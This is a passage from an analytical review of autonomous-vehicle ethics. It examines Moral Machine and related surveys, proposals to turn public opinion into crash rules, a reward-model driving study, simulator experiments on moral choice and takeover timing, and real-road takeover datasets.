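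Some of the variation was related to social conditions. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues think this is because they are used to fewer people following rules. If that is right, a car that used the global average would penalise pedestrians in some cities for crossing the road the way people there usually do.

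The participants chose to visit the website, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match the US population in gender, age, income and education. Every preference kept its direction and rank except the one between passengers and pedestrians. The exception matters because it is the only one of the nine preferences directly about how a car should divide harm between its occupants and people outside. Reweighting also cannot correct for any interest in driverless cars that brought people to the website.

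### When people can ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a person's age or gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should choose between groups. Half had to pick a group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

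Awad and colleagues objected to the wording in a reply that *Nature* printed with the paper. The first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third was described only as treating lives equally. One could just as well describe the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in another survey, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The exception was the question about the law, on which 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying it.

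The reply also included new data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, 585,531 users had set a slider for each of the nine preferences, with the middle position expressing indifference. They still favoured the young, but on social status the most common answer was equal treatment, even though users had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's decisions, which may have kept some answers close to that position. This makes the change on status more convincing, because users had to move the slider to make it.

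The most common answer, both on the sliders and in Bigman and Gray's main survey, was that a car should treat passengers and pedestrians equally. So people who judge as onlookers have little preference between the two, while Bonnefon and colleagues' participants had a clear one once they imagined buying the car.

Some recent studies have put these questions to language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) includes a rerun of Bonnefon and colleagues' survey about riding with a family member. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 scenarios of the Moral Machine type and measured how far each model's nine preferences were from the human ones:

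distance = √(sum over the nine preferences of (model's effect − human effect)²)

Such work cannot show whether people's views have changed since the original surveys. A small distance is also a doubtful goal, because a model at distance zero would favour executives over homeless people as strongly as the Moral Machine's visitors did, and most of those who used the sliders did not endorse that preference.

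### From answers to rules

*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) summarises a proposal by Noothigattu and others for turning people's answers into policy by vote. Each participant judges a few pairs of outcomes, and software learns from these choices how that person would rank outcomes they have never seen. The software then summarises everyone's rankings and applies a voting rule to them whenever a new dilemma arises, since there would be no time to hold an actual vote.

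Awad, Anderson and colleagues prefer to extract a principle that people can read. They took 16 scenarios from the Moral Machine, with about 15,500 answers from roughly 1,200 people, and treated the majority's choice in each as correct. They described each action by whom it spares. In one scenario, the majority chose to have the car swerve and kill one woman crossing illegally rather than stay on course and kill two men crossing legally.

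| | Stay | Swerve | Swerve minus stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People spared | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Females | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Males | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adults | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Young people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legality | −1 | 2 | 3 |

A negative number for females or males means that the action kills them. For legality, it means that the people spared were crossing illegally.

The learning algorithm looks for minimum values in the last column. It starts with minimums so low that every action passes, then raises them until all the rejected actions fail. If some of the preferred actions now fail too, it adds another set of minimums for them. For the 16 majority choices, it found that one action is preferable to another if the difference is at least −2 for legality, at least −1 for young people, and either at least −3 for females or at least 2 for males.

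This rule is more complicated than it needs to be, because a single condition on legality would have been enough. In all 16 scenarios the majority spared whoever was crossing legally, so the difference in legality was 3 for every preferred action and −3 for every rejected one. The conditions on gender and age come from the way the algorithm searches, but they could still affect the verdict in a new case. Awad, Anderson and colleagues summarize the policy as sparing people who cross legally over those who cross illegally.

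Even this simple version is hard to accept in some of the cases it is based on. In one scenario, the majority chose to save one boy crossing legally and kill two girls crossing illegally. The preference for saving more lives was among the strongest in the Moral Machine as a whole, but the majority put legality first in every one of these 16 scenarios where the two conflicted. An average over millions of scenarios may therefore be a poor guide to what people would choose in a particular one.

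Votes on pairs of actions can also fail to produce a winner when a car has more than two options. Suppose a third of voters rank swerving left first, going straight second and swerving right third. Another third rank them straight, right, left, and the rest rank them right, left, straight. Two-thirds then prefer left to straight, two-thirds prefer straight to right, and two-thirds prefer right to left, so whatever the car does, most voters would have preferred a different action.

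Awad, Anderson and colleagues propose that experts choose which features the scenarios include, and that the public's answers break ties where the experts cannot agree. This reduces the risk of a majority imposing its interests on a minority, but it gives the experts a lot of power, because a feature they leave out cannot appear in the rule.

### Whether a majority should decide

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it is a mistake to collect philosophers' or the public's verdicts on crashes and then make cars follow them. If a car relies on machine learning, all of its training affects how it behaves. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car on many dilemmas, but the other replies that this could make it worse at ordinary driving and lead to more crashes.

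Suppose training on dilemmas would save ten lives a year in such cases but raise deaths in ordinary driving from 2,000 to 2,020. The programmers should then leave the dilemmas out, even if the car will sometimes hit five people instead of one. They would be applying the principle of saving more lives, which most people endorse in the dilemma, to the choice of how to train the car. This argument depends on whether training on dilemmas makes the car worse at ordinary driving, which engineers would have to test. It doesn't count against asking the public about principles or about the risks of ordinary driving.

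A more fundamental objection concerns human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in securing the rights it contains. If most people in a country would rather save the young, a car that follows the majority's wishes puts older people at greater risk because of their age, and their right to life should not depend on a vote. Many of those at risk will never have taken part in the survey or been able to afford the car. The survey also might not protect the manufacturer in court, because judges in negligence cases decide for themselves what a reasonable person would have done.

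Awad and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that policymakers need not follow the public on age or gender and that their data were not the final word on what society wants. They asked because people who reject the rules may refuse to use the cars, which would then save nobody. Keeling's point that acceptance does not make a rule right still holds, but a government that wants to ban distinctions by age should know that it will have to defend the ban after a child dies.

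The human-rights objection is strongest against rules that rank people by age, gender or status, which most of Bigman and Gray's participants also rejected. It is weaker against a vote on how much risk a car's occupants may impose on a cyclist, because such a rule would apply to anyone who rides a bicycle. But in a country where most voters drive and few cycle, the majority might choose a level of risk that is unfair to cyclists. It seems better to first set a maximum risk for every road user, as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does, and then let the public choose only among policies within that limit.

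### Training a model on two people's judgements

Researchers can also train a model directly on people's judgements instead of writing a rule. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025) describes a method for studying moral judgement in driving, which researchers tried out on philosophers. The method is meant to produce training data for automated vehicles. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a model in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Their system would take over from a car's ordinary software only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and would then stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Keeping the system separate from the ordinary software might avoid the conflict that Basl and Behrends describe, as long as it never intervenes by mistake.

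Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. They used 160 of the scenarios for training and 40 for testing. Under their utilitarian standard, the correct action was the one that would hit the fewest pedestrians. This was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

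Two people with no training in ethics then compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethically appropriate. Mbrice and colleagues fitted a reward model to these choices, which is a network that gives each action a score. It uses a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The driving policy then learned by trial and error to get a high reward, of which 70% came from the reward model and 30% from fixed safety rules.

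The resulting policy chose the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Mbrice and colleagues then trained the policy on a reward calculated directly from the scenario instead of human feedback, and accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the model had faithfully learned the ethics people practise.

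Their evidence does not support this conclusion. Two raters are too few to distinguish a common human preference from a personal one, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding concerns this pair. They also do not report how often the raters chose self-sacrifice, so readers cannot check whether the model learned it from them. Self-sacrifice would not explain the low score well either, because the utilitarian standard counts only pedestrians, so hitting a wall to save them counts as a correct choice.

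The pattern of errors suggests a technical fault. The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left in the 200 scenarios. If the test set had the same mix of correct answers as the full set, 20 of its 40 scenarios required swerving left, and the policy got all 20 wrong but 17 of the other 20 right. Raters who disliked intervening would have discouraged swerving in both directions, but the policy still swerved right. It is hard to see what human value would produce that result, unless the scenarios on the two sides differed in some morally important way.

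Overfitting is a likelier explanation. A reward model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Mbrice and colleagues report that, during training, the reward model's scores levelled off at a high value while performance on the utilitarian standard kept falling. They describe this as overfitting to noise in the human preferences, which would mean the model did not faithfully learn what the raters valued.

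The 90.3% is also less informative than it looks. The direct reward reflected the same standard that Mbrice and colleagues used to mark the answers, so the result shows that the policy could learn the standard when rewarded directly for following it. The figure is a peak from the training curve and cannot be a score on the 40 test scenarios, where scores are multiples of 2.5%. Another check showed that training was stable, but its right answer was always to stay on course, so a policy could pass it by ignoring the scenario.

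A better test would replace the two raters with a program that always picks the action with fewer casualties and leave everything else unchanged. If the policy still never swerved left, human ethics could not be the cause. If its accuracy rose to about 90%, the raters' choices would be a more plausible explanation, and researchers could repeat the experiment with a few hundred people.

### What an answer leaves out about driving

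None of these surveys recorded anyone driving. The Moral Machine's main analysis kept any answer that took up to 30 minutes, while the driver behind the lorry in the earlier example had four seconds. Visitors to the Moral Machine also knew exactly who would die in each outcome. A survey could describe uncertain outcomes, as Basl and Behrends point out, but participants would still read the probabilities rather than judge them from a moving car. Researchers have used virtual reality to bring such choices closer to driving.

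The scenarios also leave out most of the decisions drivers make. None of the Moral Machine's twenty characters is a cyclist, and the car cannot slow down or move over by half a metre. Someone who always spares pedestrians on the website may still pass them too closely on the way to work without ever thinking of it as a moral choice.

Takeover logs might also favour occupants more than the public thinks right, because people who take over, other than remote operators, are inside the car. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants were less willing to give up protection when they imagined owning the car. But people who say they want a protective car may still swerve away from a child before they have thought about their own safety, and only a record of what they did can show whether this happens.

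## Simulator experiments on choosing and taking over under time pressure

Two kinds of simulator experiment are relevant to whether ethical choices can be learned from human takeovers. In virtual-reality dilemmas, participants have a few seconds to choose whom a car will hit. In takeover experiments, participants have to take back control of an automated car, usually with no moral choice to make. A driver who takes over at the last second in front of a pedestrian has to regain control and make a moral choice.

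### Choosing whom to hit in virtual reality

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Most were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and the participant chose a lane with the arrow keys. Participants could not brake, and the keys stopped working about 15 metres before impact so that nobody could avoid the choice by weaving between lanes. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and in some trials one lane was empty. Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

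Sütfeld and colleagues then fitted a value-of-life model, which gives each obstacle a number. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model that Mbrice and colleagues fitted to their raters' choices, but uses X in place of the difference between two scores:

X = value of the right-hand obstacle − value of the left-hand obstacle + effect of the starting lane + general preference for one lane

The larger X is, the more likely the participant is to drive in the left lane. With four seconds to decide, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65.5% chance of being spared if the lane itself does not affect the choice.

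The model correctly predicted 91.6% of the four-second choices when tested on trials it had not been fitted to. But a simpler model with one value each for empty lanes, objects, animals, single humans, and groups did almost as well, at 91.2%. So most of the accuracy came from people's general preference for hitting an object rather than an animal, and an animal rather than a person. There were few direct comparisons between people. The fitted values predicted that participants would hit the man rather than the woman 42% of the time, but participants actually hit him in four of the five trials that offered this choice. Five trials are too few to establish a bias or to show that the model is right about such choices. Sütfeld and colleagues also left out three people whose choices contradicted the model more than half the time. This can have raised the accuracy only slightly, but those three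 may have had different values.

With one second to decide, the model's accuracy fell to 80.8%, and the fitted values covered only half the range. When one lane was empty, participants still hit the obstacle in the other lane in 2.8% of slow trials and 12% of fast ones, presumably by mistake. If mistakes reversed choices at these rates in every trial, accuracy would have fallen to about 83.5% without any change in what people wanted to do. Mistakes could therefore explain about three-quarters of the drop. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether people's preferences had also become less clear.

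Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, used a similar set-up with 189 participants, whose average age was 24. They always had four seconds to choose, and the car travelled at 36 km/h. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six in the other, at most 12 of the 189 hit the larger group. Participants also tended to spare younger people. They mostly did so even when the adult was kneeling and no taller than the child, which suggests that they were not just reacting to size. Most participants drove onto the pavement and hit someone there to spare a larger group in the road. In other trials, the only way to avoid a group was to drive off a cliff. More participants did this as the group grew, up to a group size of about five.

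*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) later tested whether the time limit was producing these results. It found no clear difference between people who had about four seconds in virtual reality and people who had unlimited time at an ordinary screen. In a second experiment, 93 participants had either about four seconds or between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds. The shorter limit weakened their preference for sparing the young over the old. Participants given less time were no more likely to stay in their lane, so they had not simply frozen. They may have mistaken an old person for a younger one, or run out of time to weigh the two.

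### Taking back control

Takeover experiments usually measure how quickly people respond. Researchers vary the warning time, distraction, urgency and traffic. For example, Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, gave 40 drivers three or five seconds to take over and avoid an obstacle in light or heavy traffic.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the average takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when a sound or vibration alerted them rather than only a visual signal or nothing. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down, but age had no consistent effect. Times also varied more in conditions with a longer average. The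 effect of urgency makes takeover times hard to interpret, because a driver who takes six seconds may have needed all six or may have seen no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a distinction between ability and motivation.

Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the averages also don't show how slow some individuals were. The analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how drivers differed when there was no emergency. Their 26 participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers with a second task were slower and varied more. The slowest would have been much too late in the abrupt handovers that the German commission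 wanted manufacturers to design out, although they would probably have hurried in an emergency. Conversely, the researchers warned against using experiments on emergencies to set the lead time for routine handovers, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*.

A driver who has responded to a takeover request may not yet have the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers pressed a takeover button between 1.95 and 5.55 seconds after the request, then took another 0.05 to 21.2 seconds to regain control.

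Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, studied this recovery more closely by recording the eye movements, arm muscle activity and steering of 15 drivers who had to take over and avoid an obstacle. The drivers hardly steered in the first second, steered too much between about two and six seconds, and were steady after that. In six seconds, a car travelling at 80 km/h covers about 130 metres. The drivers first tensed their arm muscles all at once and only later coordinated them. They looked around before steering, but less thoroughly when they had less time. From the eye and steering records, Zhang and colleagues infer that drivers picked a lane before they had fully understood the scene, then revised their decision. With only 15 drivers, the boundaries between these stages are approximate. Still, a takeover log that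 covers only the first few seconds may contain a lot of oversteering that the driver never intended.

A warning can also influence what the driver does. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had 45 people watch driving videos and press a button when told to change lane or speed. They responded in 585 milliseconds on average when an earlier cue had indicated which task was coming, and in 628 when it had not. A word puzzle between the cue and the task cut this advantage from 50 milliseconds to 37. These differences are tiny compared with the seconds a real takeover lasts, but they show that a specific warning prepares people for a particular action. If a car told its driver to change lane, a lane change in the log might show only that the driver had followed the instruction.

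### Doing both at once

Participants in the virtual-reality dilemmas were already watching the road, knew that a choice was coming, and changed lanes by pressing a key. Four seconds was enough for that, but a distracted driver has more to do in the same time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. A driver with a four-second warning who spent that long getting ready before starting to choose would have about 1.3 seconds left, close to the shorter limit in the 2019 dilemma experiment. This estimate is rough because people can look, decide and reach for the wheel at the same time, but it suggests that results from attentive participants with four seconds to choose will not carry over to a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

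*Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel* comes closest to combining the two kinds of experiment. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020) seated 32 people in a full-size car surrounded by screens and asked them to drive at 45 mph. The participants drove by hand throughout, but shortly before the emergency the screens went black for two seconds at a time, as if the driver kept looking away. Five pedestrians then appeared out of the fog two seconds ahead, too close for braking to help. Half of the participants also saw one pedestrian on the left. Only 43% of this group steered left and hit one person instead of five.

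This result may not reflect a refusal to kill one person to save five, because six of the other 16 participants also hit the five pedestrians, even though nobody was on the left. No plausible moral view supports that choice, so these six must have failed to see the gap, failed to act in time or lost control of the car. If the same proportion failed for such reasons in the first group, that would account for six of the nine drivers who hit five people there. The other three might have acted on a value, but with groups this small, even those three could be due to chance. Questionnaire answers support this reading, since participants who hit five people agreed about as strongly as the others that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible.

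The empty lane was therefore the most informative part of the experiment, because it let Samuel and colleagues estimate how often people hit someone they had every reason to avoid. Any claim about drivers' values has to allow for these collisions, but takeover logs have no control group from which to estimate how often they happen.

### When a swerve expresses a value

Liang and colleagues distinguish getting ready to drive, for instance by putting both hands on the wheel, from the first conscious input. They regard getting ready as largely reflexive because it takes about the same time in different scenarios. Researchers commonly identify the first conscious input as the moment when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. These thresholds cannot show that an action was conscious, because a startled driver can exceed both without making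 a decision.

A more useful test is whether the driver would have acted differently if different people had been at risk. If a driver swerves right and saves a child on the left, the swerve depended on the child if the driver would have swerved left had the child been on the right, but not if the driver would have swerved right either way.

*Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* (Wang, Miller and Zhang, 2025) reports a version of this test with 31 students. Participants approached a truck and a bus in the oncoming lane, one behind the other. Two seconds before they would have met, the vehicle behind pulled out into the participant's lane. The brakes did not work. Wang and colleagues counted sparing the bus as the utilitarian choice, presumably because a bus carries more people. When the bus pulled out, participants had to steer left towards the truck to spare it. When the truck pulled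 out, they could spare the bus by going straight on or steering right. The table gives the percentage of participants who made the utilitarian choice.

| Time from the first sight of the vehicles | Truck pulls out | Bus pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% |

The results with the truck, but not those with the bus, suggest that drivers choose to save the most people, and do so more often when they have longer to look. Participants swerved right about twice as often as left overall, probably because oncoming traffic in the United States is on the left. Wang and colleagues also suggest that participants may have cared less about the passengers of a city bus, who tend to be older and poorer. A habit of steering right is a simpler explanation, though it does not explain why fewer people spared the bus with seven seconds than with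 five.

A habit can still have moral content. Wang and colleagues think the swerve to the right may reflect what drivers have learned about risk. A driver who has always slowed down beside parked cars in case a child steps out may now do so without thinking, but the habit still expresses concern for children. Automatic reactions may even be safer. In *Highly automated driving*, a takeover experiment from 2025, drivers with better working memory were less likely to crash. Those with greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were more likely to crash, possibly because holding back a response takes time that drivers don't have in an emergency.

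Some evidence also suggests that people's concerns affect even their fast responses. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews two experiments in which researchers activated some participants' motivation to care for children. Those participants were less likely to hit a child in the simulator, especially under time pressure. Activating this motivation should have made no difference if fast responses were only reflexes.

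### Whether such choices should guide cars

Sütfeld and colleagues concluded in 2017 that value-of-life models were a viable basis for decisions in real cars, although their own model was only a starting point. Faulhaber and colleagues also offered their results as a basis for an algorithm, arguing that drivers' behavior shows what people consider acceptable.

In a 2017 commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Keeling objects that how people behave in a collision does not tell us how a car ought to behave. Anyone who claims that snap judgements determine what is right would have to explain why. Keeling thinks this would be hard, because people reason badly when their lives are in danger, while a car's designers can take their time. A car that keeps learning would also do better to start from a good moral theory than from snap judgements.

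In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) reply that their participants, when given four seconds, agreed with one another too closely for their thinking to have broken down. They add that philosophers have not agreed on a theory and that the main candidates have faults, such as utilitarianism's lack of an objective way to measure the harm each option would do. They also deny that cars should copy people unreflectively. Each value in their model is a number that engineers can read, so they could change it or remove a factor such as age.

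The agreement among participants shows that they were not guessing, but people can agree on something unjust. In the 2019 experiments, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. The German commission ruled out this kind of distinction by age. If engineers have to remove every preference that breaks a rule, most of the car's ethical choices will come from the rules rather than the data. The data could still help where the rules don't specify how much risk is acceptable. For example, Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) ask whether a car should accept a 5% risk of injuring a person to avoid almost certainly killing a dog. Most people would probably accept some risk to save the dog, and no moral theory specifies exactly how much.

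Keeling's objection is stronger against last-second choices than against four-second ones, which closely matched what people chose with unlimited time. But that match also makes the simulator less necessary, since a cheap questionnaire would have produced much the same answers. The time limit changes the answers mainly when it is so short that people make mistakes, which a car should not learn.

An early correction in a takeover log is therefore better evidence of a driver's values than a late one. A driver who takes over several seconds before reaching a cyclist and leaves more room has had time to see who is at risk and could have acted differently. A driver who swerves one second before a crash may have had no time to see who was at risk and no other option.

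### Where nobody can be hurt

Everyone in these experiments knew that the people in front of the car were not real. Some of Faulhaber and colleagues' participants said afterwards that the car had been too slow to kill anyone. One had therefore driven into the group rather than off the cliff, expecting only to injure people, and the researchers could not distinguish this from selfishness. The researchers also suspected that some of the younger participants had come mainly to try the equipment. Fifteen people dropped out because they felt sick or objected to the experiment. Anyone who refused to run people over would have been among them, so the results cannot show how common that refusal is.

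The lack of real danger in a simulator probably matters most for self-sacrifice. In one of the studies that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 70% of participants sacrificed themselves to save five to seven pedestrians, but in another, with 15 participants, nobody did. The designs differed in other ways too. Because driving off a virtual cliff doesn't hurt the participant, the 70% is weak evidence about what drivers would do on a real mountain road.

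The lack of danger may also affect choices about other people. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment using a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a footbridge. In virtual reality, 70% of participants pushed, but only 20% approved of pushing when asked in a survey. This could mean that people act differently from how they judge, or just that they find it easier to push a virtual person than a real one.

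This problem affects takeover times less, because a driver needs to find the wheel and look at the road whether or not the danger is real. But the participants in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment received a takeover request every 30 to 45 seconds, so they were probably expecting the next one, while the driver of a real car may go hours without one. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

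## Road records of when and why drivers take over

Researchers have studied takeovers on real roads by recording private cars and by asking drivers for their reasons. In these studies, researchers don't arrange the traffic or decide when a takeover will happen. Until 2026, companies that tested automated cars in California also had to report how often their safety drivers took over. Anyone who hopes to learn ethical choices from takeovers first needs to know how many involve a choice about someone's safety.

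### What drivers are doing when they take over

Wang and Zhou's dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, mostly in North America. They recorded some of the drives around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the others. The recordings come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to an ordinary car. In about a third of the clips, openpilot was controlling the car. In the rest, it only recorded while the manufacturer's own system controlled the car.

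Wang and Zhou sorted the clips by what the car was doing. Software rules picked out likely turns, lane changes and stops, and reviewers then checked the video.

| What the car was doing | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38.5% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25.5% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 18.8% |
| Changing lanes or merging | 2,581 | 15.7% |
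| Something unusual or unclear | 254 | 1.5% |

Three-fifths of the takeovers therefore involved a turn, a stop or a lane change. Wang and Zhou set these clips aside and kept 6,206 from the first group for their main analysis.

Even this sorting was uncertain. When the research team labelled 325 clips a second time without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels matched for 79.4% of the clips. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers were labelling only what the car was doing, which a video usually shows, and a driver's reason for taking over is much harder to see.

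### Closing in on the vehicle ahead

Among the remaining takeovers, drivers who braked or steered had usually begun before the automation disengaged, but the danger often kept growing afterwards. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the 2,031 conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five.

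As in the lorry example, these figures don't mean the humans drove badly. Drivers tend to take over while a situation is getting worse, and braking takes time to have an effect.

Wang and Zhou also wanted to know whether drivers take over when the automation brakes less than a human would. For this they needed an estimate of human braking. They took a formula from the 1960s that describes how drivers follow one another, and fitted it to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds after taking over. The result was

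braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × looming

where v is the car's speed in metres per second, s is the gap in metres, and looming is the closing speed divided by the gap. The formula uses looming and the gap as they were about a third of a second earlier, to allow for delays in the driver and the car. Twice as much looming means twice as much braking. Braking is also stronger at higher speeds and slightly stronger at shorter gaps. With the lorry 40 metres ahead and the car closing at 10 metres per second, looming is 0.25 per second. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the formula gives braking of about 4.4 metres per second squared. That is well above the 2.5 at which time-to-collision starts to rise.

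Wang and Zhou tested the formula on drivers whose data they had held back. Given the actual movements of the vehicle ahead, the formula predicted the gap over five seconds with a typical error of 1.3 metres. A standard car-following model not built around looming did about as well, so the good fit doesn't prove that drivers respond to looming.

They then applied the formula to the approach before each takeover. Starting from the car's real position and speed one second earlier, they simulated a second of human braking and compared the outcome with what the automation had done:

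excess looming = actual looming − looming if a human had been braking

They count a negative result as zero. Suppose the lorry was 50 metres ahead a second ago and the car has not braked. The gap is now 40 metres and looming is 0.25. Suppose also that a human would have reduced the closing speed to 8 metres per second by now. The gap would then be 41 metres and looming about 0.195, so the excess is 0.055. The excess was below 0.015 in about nine-tenths of the moments that Wang and Zhou analysed, so this would be an unusually bad approach.

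Wang and Zhou compared 1,887 episodes in which a car was closing on a vehicle ahead, 308 of which led to a takeover within three seconds. Each additional 0.01 of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second, after controlling for looming itself, its rate of change and the closing speed. Drivers were therefore more likely to take over when the car was braking less than people usually do, not just when it was getting close.

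Excess looming might help engineers find takeovers in which the driver disagreed with the automation, but it is a weak sign. Given one quarter-second that led to a takeover and one that did not, Wang and Zhou's statistical model correctly distinguished them 75.6% of the time without excess looming and 76.5% of the time with it. The formula also describes an average driver, and a cautious person may take over when there is no excess. Five of the 182 drivers in this comparison made 75 of the 308 takeovers. They may have taken over more readily, or the data may include more of their driving.

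### How many takeovers are close calls

Wang and Zhou classed a takeover as safety-critical if it met any of nine criteria. Of the 5,781 takeovers they checked, all at speeds above about 11 km/h, 749 (13%) were safety-critical.

That figure does not measure how many takeovers are dangerous in everyday driving, and Wang and Zhou do not claim it does. Four of the tests flagged roughly the most extreme 2% of cases on some measure, such as how fast the driver turned the wheel. They would flag about as many cases in a dataset of very safe driving. The tests with fixed limits are more informative. Time-to-collision fell below two seconds in 142 of the 3,662 takeovers where Wang and Zhou could measure it (3.9%), and the car slowed by more than 5 metres per second squared in 85 of the 5,781 (1.5%).

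Reviewers then gave each of the 749 cases one or more labels. In 323 cases, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the recorded signals did not match the vehicle in the video, so the automation may have failed to detect the danger rather than misjudged it. Sharp bends were involved in 122 cases, and in 82 another vehicle suddenly cut in.

The 107 cases with a large or very close vehicle nearby and the 29 with oncoming traffic most resemble a choice between road users, because moving away from one vehicle may bring the car closer to another road user. But the labels do not record who was on the other side. They also do not include pedestrians or cyclists, so the counts cannot show how often a driver took over to protect one.

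### The reasons drivers give

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot. Most also used Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system for roads other than motorways. They sorted the answers into categories that each came up at least five times.

Many drivers took over because they expected the car to fail. One said that while waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, they did not know whether the car would accelerate hard enough, so they preferred to press the accelerator themselves. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. Another driver thought the car could probably get through corners safely but took over anyway because "it doesn't drive like me".

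Drivers also took over when a passenger was uncomfortable, or to avoid confusing or angering other road users. Some were embarrassed, and one complained that after the car had stopped for someone, it would set off again while that person was still thanking the driver. Taking over for such reasons can favour the people most likely to complain. For example, a driver with impatient drivers queuing behind might take over to pass a cyclist sooner, which would put the cyclist at risk.

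Some people took over because they were in a hurry or enjoyed driving, not because of a mistake. One said the car was more careful than they would be, so they drove themselves when they wanted to save time. Others took over because the car rolled through stop signs, which many human drivers do.

The interviews are useful for identifying drivers' reasons, but they cannot show how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through online communities; 91% were men, 30% were engineers, and the average age was 42. Such enthusiasts may tolerate more odd driving than most people would, or may take over more often because they like to test the system's limits. Participants were also describing from memory software that Tesla has since changed. Nordhoff and De Winter also counted leaving the system off for a whole trip as disengagement, so some of the reasons, such as tiredness,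 may not be reasons for a takeover.

### Drivers who explained each intervention

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) collected drivers' reasons soon after each takeover. Porsche employees in Germany commuted for a week in a Porsche with a Level 1 system, which controlled the speed by keeping to the limit, slowing for bends and roundabouts, and following the vehicle ahead. After each intervention, drivers handed control back to the system and said into a smartphone why they had intervened and what they had wanted instead.

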